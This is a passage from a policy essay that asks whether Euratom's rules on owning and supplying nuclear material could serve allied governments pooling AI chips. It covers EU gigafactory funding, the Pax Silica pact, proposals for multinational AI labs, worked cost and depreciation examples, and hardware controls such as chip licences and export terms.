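Only the first phase has firm funding. The second would multiply each site's processing capacity by 2.5 to 3, but its funding depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments have not yet agreed on. A consortium would therefore have to invest before it knew whether the EU would pay four-fifths of its promised share.

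Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays companies' other doubts, which the news outlet Reporter gathered from bidders and industry experts. Their main worry was demand, since very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. EuroHPC also wants gigafactories to split their capacity equally between training and running models, while the experts estimate that current demand is about 30 per cent for training and 70 per cent for running. The public money covers only the chips, so its share of the whole cost, including buildings, staff and electricity, will be well below the advertised 34 per cent.

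These critics want to sell computing time, so they would benefit from more generous terms. But the companies are acting as though the doubts are real. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports that Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid with partners but is wary of the economics. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company that wants to build a gigafactory, complained that another unexpected delay looked unprofessional, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*. The article adds that the Commission had originally wanted to invest €20 billion, twice the current public amount.

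Some bids would also spread a gigafactory over several countries. A group led by the Nordic telecoms company Telia wants to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. It argues that this would give it more sources of clean power and make it less dependent on any one site. But chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, which is much harder between countries than inside one building. The regulation requires at least one site in such a network to be, by itself, as large as a gigafactory, which should limit the problem.

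### A pact without common property

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with allies and partners including Japan, South Korea and Britain. The pact is meant to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It is reportedly non-binding and has no joint funds, so it cannot buy or allocate chips. A government can leave without giving up anything it owns.

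Pax Silica addresses whether allies can get chips in the first place, which EuroHPC mostly does not. The United States has the leading designers of AI chips and controls exports of those chips, and several of its partners make chips or the machines that produce them. Informal cooperation may be enough for countries that each control something the others need, but a country that only buys chips has less assurance because nobody has promised to supply it.

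### Why allies want their own compute now

The United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent, according to Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a paper published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They give these counts for October 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

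| Country or group | H100 equivalents | Relative to the US |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 | 100% |
| China | 231,000 | 21% |
| The other six G7 countries together | 79,000 | 7% |

The figures come from the research group Epoch AI, whose dataset covers only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, so the shares are more reliable than the totals. Epoch assigns machines to the country where they are located. An American company's data centre in Ireland counts as European, so the EU's share of ownership could be smaller than 5 per cent.

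Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries without leading AI models must choose between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can restrict service, hold back the best versions or copy sensitive data. If they avoid foreign systems, their economies and armed forces may fall behind.

The interruption of access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is an example of the first risk. Customers of the American company Anthropic use the model over the internet and have no copy, so they cannot restore access themselves when it stops, whatever the reason. Shared chips would not have restored access, because Anthropic keeps the model, but they would have let allied governments run another model if they had one that was good enough.

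Buying more chips also creates dependence. In a joint trade statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to stop the technology from leaking to countries of concern. The intended purchase is comparable in size to the whole gigafactory programme. Stan (2026) observes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the chips in Europe's gigafactories will still be American. A European owner could decide who uses them, but would need American suppliers for spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips.

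### Three proposals for building AI together

| Proposal | Members | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford blueprint, November 2025 | Mid-sized economies outside the United States and China | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure |
| CERN for AI, early 2025 | EU and European Economic Area countries, with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada | €30–35 billion over the first three years |
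| Allied partnership, September 2024 | The United States, its allies and AI companies | Hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, if costs follow their trend |

The Oxford paper argues for sharing because training a model costs the same however many countries use it. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. The paper projects that the most expensive training run in 2028 will cost $6.6 billion, on a cluster worth $20.6 billion. Five countries that each trained such a model would spend $33 billion in total on training, while training one together would cost them $6.6 billion.

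Abecassis and colleagues propose starting with public supercomputers that Europe has or is planning, such as JUPITER with its 24,000 chips, and then adding the gigafactories. They want the partnership to rely as little as possible on chips that are outside its members' territory or belong to foreign companies. This does not require common ownership, because a French company could own chips in France and sell time on them to the partnership.

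The blueprint optimistically counted on five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, and valued the EU's commitments at more than €20 billion. A year later, the EU has firm funding of about €1 billion for the gigafactories, and none is likely to operate before 2028. Even if the six smaller G7 countries could combine all 79,000 of their existing H100 equivalents, they would have less compute than one of the American clusters that the Centre for Future Generations described in early 2025.

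The authors answer this objection by arguing that money and chips do not decide everything. The Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the leading models while spending less, and 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. A sceptic could reply that this supports the cheaper strategy of adopting models that others publish for anyone to run. The authors think such models will fall further behind as governments restrict their release, but they give inconsistent figures for the current gap, three months in one place and more than six in another.

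The Centre for Future Generations makes the most detailed institutional proposal of the three. It proposes a single laboratory to build trustworthy AI systems, with its own researchers and a budget for outside teams. Member countries would have ultimate control through a Member Representative Board, and tiered membership could let more countries join without giving all of them access to sensitive technology.

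The centre recommends setting up the laboratory as a joint undertaking under Article 187 of the EU's general treaty, as EuroHPC was. A joint undertaking can own property, and the centre expects the laboratory to earn money by renting out computing capacity. The laboratory would therefore probably both own and possess its chips, and its management would decide who used them. Ownership would be much more concentrated than in the gigafactories, and the laboratory would cost about as much as all seven of them combined. Governments would also have to provide most of the money, whereas two-thirds of the gigafactory investment is supposed to be private.

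In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. It would move the largest training runs into shared facilities with strong security controls. The partners would begin with a pilot project, increase investment if it worked, absorb competing projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that a joint project would be more legitimate and secure than one run by a technology company or a single state.

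His cost estimate assumes that training keeps growing at its recent pace. A single run in 2030 could then need tens of millions of H100 equivalents and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. He acknowledges that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if models stopped improving with scale or developers found ways to train them with far fewer chips.

The main incentive for joining in Belfield's plan is access to advanced chips. The American government can offer this without owning the chips because it controls their export. A member that left the partnership could expect to lose its supply, so a right to leave would be worth less in practice than in EuroHPC.

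The proposals differ most over whether an alliance should include the United States. Belfield treats American leadership as the way for allies to get chips, while the Oxford proposal aims to protect its member countries from American as well as Chinese pressure. A partnership without the United States would still have to buy American chips at first, and one led by the United States would leave its members exposed to policy changes in Washington.

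### No proposal based on Euratom

Nobody appears to have proposed a Euratom-style body to own allies' AI chips. Belfield borrows from the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Oxford authors cite Airbus and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The Centre for Future Generations combines the models of CERN and ARPA, an American defence agency that funds ambitious research.

One likely reason is that the Oxford authors and the Centre for Future Generations want governments to build something new together, as CERN's members do with their accelerators. Euratom's founders instead had to decide who would own material in reactors that governments and companies ran separately. Separate companies likewise hold most AI chips in allied countries, and they will keep using them whether or not governments build a joint laboratory.

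## Which parts of Euratom's arrangement would work for AI chips?

Euratom's control over supply contracts would suit AI chips better than its ownership rules would. Neither would achieve much unless the allies also controlled who can log in to the machines. Nobody appears to have assessed how each of Euratom's rules would apply to chips, so these are debatable inferences from the treaty, its history and published research on controlling chips.

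### Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares the production of enriched uranium with that of AI models. Uranium ore becomes a concentrate and then, after enrichment, reactor fuel or bomb material. Chipmakers turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models that fall below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow, expensive and possible to monitor. Sastry and colleagues found the comparison encouraging because governments have more or less managed the risks of enrichment for decades.

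They also noted that the analogy is inexact. Data passes through a chip much as uranium passes through a centrifuge, so a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

The Community has never owned centrifuges, only enriched uranium and plutonium. In AI, the closest counterpart to that material is the trained model, while chips are more like the centrifuges. Allies who pooled title to chips would therefore be pooling the kind of equipment that Euratom's six founders kept out of common ownership. A closer precedent is the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946, which proposed an international authority that would own the dangerous plants, but governments never carried it out.

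Owning the models instead of the chips would be difficult because people can copy models, and common ownership would not get the copies back. Sastry and colleagues found no nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Knowing how a bomb works is rarely enough to build one, but someone with moderate expertise who has the weights can skip the expensive training and run the model on far fewer chips.

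*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that non-state actors play a large part in developing it, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz answers that nuclear history can be useful even if AI doesn't closely resemble nuclear technology, for instance by showing that a policy that worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI.

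Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, is a much harsher critic. In April 2026 he called it "lunacy" to compare selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as Anthropic's chief executive had done, according to NDTV's *'Lunacy'*. He later added that a billion people have Nvidia graphics chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. That is a good reason not to treat a single chip like a bomb, but a weaker reason not to treat 40,000 linked chips like an enrichment plant. If chips are that common, a pool would need a size threshold below which its rules wouldn't apply. Article 74 of Euratom's treaty lets the Commission exempt small research quantities from the supply rules, and Sastry and colleagues likewise recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

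Four other differences affect who should own what:

| | Nuclear fuel | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of use | Burning consumes part of the fuel | Use hardly wears chips out, but newer ones make them obsolete within years |
| Where the user is | At the reactor | Anywhere with a network connection |
| Number of suppliers | Many mines and several enrichers | One to three companies at many steps |
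| What comes out | Electricity, and plutonium that someone must extract and move | Models that people can copy |

On suppliers, Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the main nuclear exporters control.

### Four allies and 100,000 chips

Suppose four allies each buy 25,000 chips at $30,000 apiece, $3 billion in all, and agree that a common body, the pool, will own them. They install 40,000 chips in one country, the host, and 20,000 in each of the others. These figures are invented and leave out buildings and electricity. For scale, the Centre for Future Generations argued in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that Europe would probably need about 200,000 Nvidia superchips, each with two AI processors, to compete with the leading companies by 2026.

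Article 89 would book the chips as follows, with plus signs for credits and minus signs for debits:

| | Host | Each of the other three | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips become the pool's property | +$750m | +$750m | −$3,000m |
| Pool leaves chips with the holders | −$1,200m | −$600m | +$3,000m |
| Balance | −$450m | +$150m | $0 |
| Loss in the first year, over a five-year life | $240m | $120m | $0 |

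The host owes $450 million for the 15,000 chips that the other allies bought and sent to it, and each of them can claim $150 million. Once the host pays, every ally has paid for exactly the chips in its own territory. The pool owns $3 billion of equipment and has a net position of zero.

The host now holds chips worth $1.2 billion. If their value falls in equal steps over five years, the host bears a $240 million loss in the first year, because Article 89(2) puts any loss on the holder. If it returned the chips at the end of that year, the pool would credit it with $960 million. If a new generation of chips had halved the market price by then, the pool would credit it with only $600 million under the sensible reading of Article 89.

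Under these rules no ally subsidises another, which finance ministries would like. But the rules also remove most of the pooling, because each ally pays for its own chips, uses them as it likes and bears their loss in value, as it would without a pool.

Common title would still mean that the host could not sell the chips as their owner to a country outside the alliance, and that the pool could try to reclaim smuggled chips. But it would complicate borrowing for data centre companies that use their chips as collateral, because lenders would want to know what a right of use is worth in a bankruptcy. Euratom's treaty never settled that question for fuel.

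### What changes when the pool controls the schedule

A utility loses value by burning fuel, but gets electricity in return. A chip loses value whether or not anyone uses it, so the account becomes unfair if the allies start sharing time. Suppose the pool gives each ally a quarter of the total, equal to the full-time use of 25,000 chips:

| | Host | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it holds | 40,000 | 20,000 |
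| Chips' worth of time it gets | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Loss it bears as holder | $240m | $120m |
| Loss in proportion to its use | $150m | $150m |
| Difference | Pays $90m too much | Pays $30m too little |

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the political economist Elinor Ostrom's research on shared fisheries and irrigation systems to AI. One of Ostrom's principles is that members' burdens should match what they take out, and a pool that broke this principle every year would be unstable. The allies could fix this by charging for time. Each chip loses $6,000 in value per year, so the charge would be about 68 cents per chip-hour, before electricity and staff. They would also drop the $450 million settlement, because each ally would already have paid for a quarter of the chips and received a quarter of the time.

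The pool would then hold $3 billion of equipment for its members, who would share a loss of $600 million in the first year. It would need prices, accounts and managers. Euratom's Agency never had to become a business like this because the holders of the material bore all the losses.

In return, the allies could finish training runs sooner. A run that takes three months on the host's 40,000 chips would take at least six months at a site with 20,000. If the allies took turns, each could use the large site for three months a year. They also wouldn't need to link chips in different countries for a single run.

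The schedule does not require common ownership. Futurium's *Federated Coordination for European AI Infrastructure*, a proposal posted on a European Commission discussion site, would allocate work across Europe's supercomputers and AI Factories while countries kept their own machines. Garrido-Merchán makes a similar theoretical point, that a commons differs from a company or a state programme because its members hold the decision rights together.

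### Who can switch the chips off?

An ally that owns a quarter of a schedule on paper needs some way to make the host respect it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of monitoring and controlling chips by how ready they are. Four are relevant here:

| Control | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The operator suspends a user or limits the chips it can reach | In use now |
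| Location checks | Trusted servers time a chip's reply to a coded message, and a quick reply proves that it is nearby | Near-term, using software |
| Licences | The chip needs regular signed permission and otherwise slows down or stops | Needs research |
| Joint approval | A training run starts only when several parties have signed with cryptographic keys | Speculative, with no prototype |

Accounts would be enough for daily scheduling among friendly governments. But they depend on an operator in the host country, and the host's government could order that operator to ignore the other governments.

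Licences would let the pool control chips in someone else's possession, which Euratom has never been able to do with its property. The Commission cannot shut down a reactor from Brussels. Under one scheme that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence expired would fall to 1 per cent of its performance, so the pool could make a seized cluster nearly useless by not renewing its licences. The four allies could require three of their four signatures for each renewal, so that no host could renew licences alone and no single member could block renewal.

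The technology would arrive too late for the chips in the example. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Chips bought today with a five-year life would be worth little or nothing by then.

The politics may be harder. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote switches because a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, would control them. The International Atomic Energy Agency works with its members' consent and has no such switch for nuclear plants. The objection is weaker among four allies that share the keys equally, but it applies in full if the manufacturer also keeps a key.

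Whoever holds the keys controls the chips, even if someone else legally owns the chips. Legal ownership might help a government explain to its parliament why a foreign official can switch off a machine in its territory, as it may have helped justify Euratom's inspectors in 1958.

### Rented chips would empty the pool

A company that needs 10,000 chips for three months will often rent them from a cloud provider. The nearest equivalent in Euratom's treaty is a contract for processing, such as enrichment, which the Agency does not have to sign under Article 75.

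That exemption does little harm to Euratom because the uranium returns to its customer in Europe, where the Community owns it and inspectors check it. When a European company trains a model on rented chips in Virginia, the chips stay there, and at most a copy of the model comes back. A pool that owned chips would own nothing in this transaction, and its rules on supply contracts would not apply, so companies that disliked the pool could avoid it by renting chips abroad.

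Article 86 covers material imported by any "person". Under the same wording, an American cloud company that shipped 50,000 chips to a data centre in an allied country would lose title to them on arrival, so it might build elsewhere. If the allies exempted foreign companies, as Article 75(c) exempts foreign customers' uranium, they would leave out some of the largest clusters on their territory.

It would be better to base the rules on use. The pool could treat rentals above some number of chip-hours as supply contracts that require a signature. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, and Ansari rates that kind of monitoring as ready now. Customers could still split their work among several providers to stay under the threshold, so the providers would have to compare records.

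France and the heads of 25 European cloud companies want public buyers to reserve part of their cloud spending for providers that pass tests of ownership and "effective control", according to ICLE, a policy group critical of such rules. Tests of the provider would suit rented capacity better than Euratom-style ownership of the chips, because the customer's main risk is that whoever controls the provider will cut off access.

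### Buying through one office

The Agency has a right of option, which gives it first call on what members produce. A similar right over AI chips would cover almost nothing in most alliances. Ansari names three companies that make the most advanced processors: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. Allies without any of these three countries would hold an option like the Agency's on European uranium ore, under which nothing is delivered any more.

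If Taiwan or South Korea joined, the option would be valuable and the manufacturer's customers would fight it. TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs, rather as Urenco enriches other companies' uranium, and an alliance that seized a share of Nvidia's order would damage the business that made the option worth having. (The parallel is imperfect because TSMC, not its customer, supplies the silicon.)

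The exclusive right to conclude contracts would work better for chips. A pool office that had to sign every large chip purchase would learn the price, quantity and destination of each order, which competing buyers would not tell one another. It could refuse a contract that tied a member to one supplier for 20 years, as the Agency reportedly did when Hungary arranged to buy Russian fuel. It might also even out prices. Article 69 lets the Agency propose that all users who have placed orders pay the same price. If large buyers paid $29,000 per chip for 80,000 chips and small buyers paid $34,000 per chip for 20,000, the equalized price would be $30,000.

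Buyers would object that signatures take time and that chips lose value faster than uranium. If the Agency took its full ten working days and the host's 40,000 chips sat idle for those two weeks, the host would lose about $9 million of their value, or 0.8 per cent of the price. It would lose nothing if the review ran while the manufacturer was filling the order.

A bigger risk is losing a place in the manufacturer's queue to a buyer that doesn't need the office's signature. The office could largely prevent this by approving framework contracts before anyone places an order. It would also need a stricter deadline than the Agency's ten days, which restart whenever the Agency asks a question and receives the answer. If the Agency is too slow or too expensive, Article 66 lets users buy directly with the Commission's permission, which lasts a year. For chips, that permission would need to come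 within days.

An office that controls contracts would still miss some sales. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At one to two kilowatts per chip, including supporting equipment, that is at least 750,000 chips. Euratom also had trouble with intermediaries in the 1980s, but chips are harder for customs officers to detect than plutonium because they give off no radiation. The office would need to keep a register of serial numbers and make occasional visits to count the chips, much as Euratom keeps accounts of fuel.

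### Sharing out too few chips

Under Article 60, the Agency divides scarce material in proportion to orders. Officials can roughly check a utility's order against the amount of fuel its reactors can burn. But AI companies can nearly always find a use for more chips, so officials would have trouble telling an inflated order from an honest one.

The pool could instead cap each order by the electricity available at the site. A chip with its share of cooling and networking draws well over a kilowatt, so a site with a 50-megawatt connection cannot run 50,000 of them. The pool could also require deposits. Article 61 allows the Agency to take advance payments, either as security or to help it meet its own long-term commitments to producers. The second purpose might be the most useful part of the supply chapter for chips, because a pool could use its members' deposits to reserve manufacturing capacity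 years ahead.

Proportional sharing would also work less well for chips than for fuel. A utility that gets two-thirds of its fuel can still run its reactors for less time, but if five buyers each receive a fifth of a large cluster, none of them may be able to train a leading model. Taking turns on the whole cluster would be fairer and more useful, but someone would have to control the schedule.

The ban on privileged access would matter more for chips than it has for uranium. The host's researchers would work near the operators, so they could get the best time slots or jump the queue when a machine fails. All four allies would notice such favoritism if they could read the scheduling records.

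A related clause in Article 52 stops the Agency from favouring one lawful use over another. This would be a problem for AI chips, because many advocates of public compute want to favour some uses. Steering chips towards beneficial uses is one of the main policies that Sastry and colleagues discuss. Allies who wanted to put medical research or AI safety ahead of advertising would have to leave this clause out, then agree on what counts as beneficial.

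### When a member claims a military need

Euratom's defence exception works tolerably because military material physically goes elsewhere. Safeguards stop when a plant starts processing plutonium for a weapon. Chips have no equivalent stage, because an operator can switch the same cluster from designing drugs to planning air strikes just by loading different software.

Any member could therefore take back its chips by declaring a military need. If the host withdrew 10,000 under a rule like Article 84, the pool would shrink to 90,000 and each ally's share to 22,500. The host would then have 32,500, including the 10,000 it withdrew, and the other three would have paid for part of its defence programme.

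Inspectors could not easily verify the claim. Ansari reports that software can tell AI training from other computing with 95 per cent accuracy when the cloud provider cooperates. But the software would not show whether the model was for a hospital or a navy, and governments would not let allies read the code to find out.

The allies could avoid the argument by counting a member's military use against its quota. The host would keep its 10,000 chips and receive only 15,000 from the pool, so the others would still get 25,000 each. Nobody would have to judge the host's reasons. Members could also keep some chips outside the pool from the start, at their own expense, for secret work that needs separate buildings. These rules would not stop a member from seizing the whole site in a war, and probably no rule would.

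### Facing Washington together

Negotiating as one party was the Community's most useful practice in its dealings with the United States, and it would probably be the most useful for chip buyers too. In 2026 the Commission urged EU governments to join Pax Silica, the American-led pact on chip supply, as a bloc, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. France objected that the pact would colonise Europe.

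France's complaint has some basis because the supplier's control does not end with the sale. American export law can restrict where a chip goes next. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huang told shareholders in June 2026 that Nvidia would put American national security ahead of sales, and that he called data centres built from smuggled chips unworkable. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* finds risks of dependency in both the hardware and the software of the planned Gigafactories. Renda's *Sanctuaries or Cathedrals* (2025) raised the same concern about Europe's smaller AI Factories, which rely mostly on one supplier. Common ownership of the chips would not change American export law, Nvidia's priorities or these risks of dependency.

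The Community never escaped American conditions on American uranium, but in 1995 it obtained long-term consent in advance. This suggests that a chip pool could accept such conditions but ask for one licence covering all its sites, so that members could move chips between them without new approvals, and for notice before any suspension.

Advance notice would have been valuable to allies in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that Washington acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and did not seriously consider the effect on its allies. An agreement would at least require US officials to contact their allies, though the United States could still break or suspend it.

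American policy has also changed quickly in both directions. According to NDTV, the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for a 25 per cent fee to the government. By December 2026 the US had issued a new export rule and, according to Nanos and colleagues, more legislation was on the way. That month Senator Bernie Moreno told Nvidia's Huang at a hearing that someone could use the company's chips as weapons to kill Americans (Gioino 2026, *‘You don’t make Uncrustables’*). So a government that buys chips with a five-year life has good reason to want terms that last five years.

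It is less clear what the allies could offer in return. In 1958 the United States wanted Euratom to succeed and had uranium to sell, and by the late 1970s the Europeans had their own enrichment plants. Buyers of chips have no such alternative yet, but the Netherlands has ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan and South Korea have the factories. An alliance that included these countries could bargain. Four countries that only bought chips would have little to offer except a large order, and Nvidia has already had many of those.

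### Would the shortage last?

Euratom's founders designed the Agency for a uranium shortage that had ended by the time it opened. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, doubts that control over chips can last either. He argues that American restrictions are pushing Chinese companies towards local suppliers, and points to the $47 billion fund that China launched in May 2024 to develop its chip industry. Ansari estimates that by about 2032, or 2036 on a more optimistic view, manufacturing could be too dispersed for controls built into chips to work. Developers are also learning to train equally good models with less computing.

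A pool might suit chips better than uranium in one respect, because chip shortages can recur with each new generation. Uranium mined in 1960 was as good as uranium mined in 1950, so a surplus ended the scarcity for everyone. With chips, buyers queue for the new generation even as the old one becomes plentiful. A pool's powers might therefore be useful every two or three years, though only for the newest hardware.

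Nobody can predict whether that pattern will continue, so the allies should make the powers expire. In November 1956 the German cabinet proposed that the monopoly continue after four years only if a qualified majority voted for it. That rule would suit chips better than the review the Six adopted. After four years, the four allies' first 100,000 chips would have lost 80 per cent of their value, and the governments would have to decide anyway whether to buy the next batch together.
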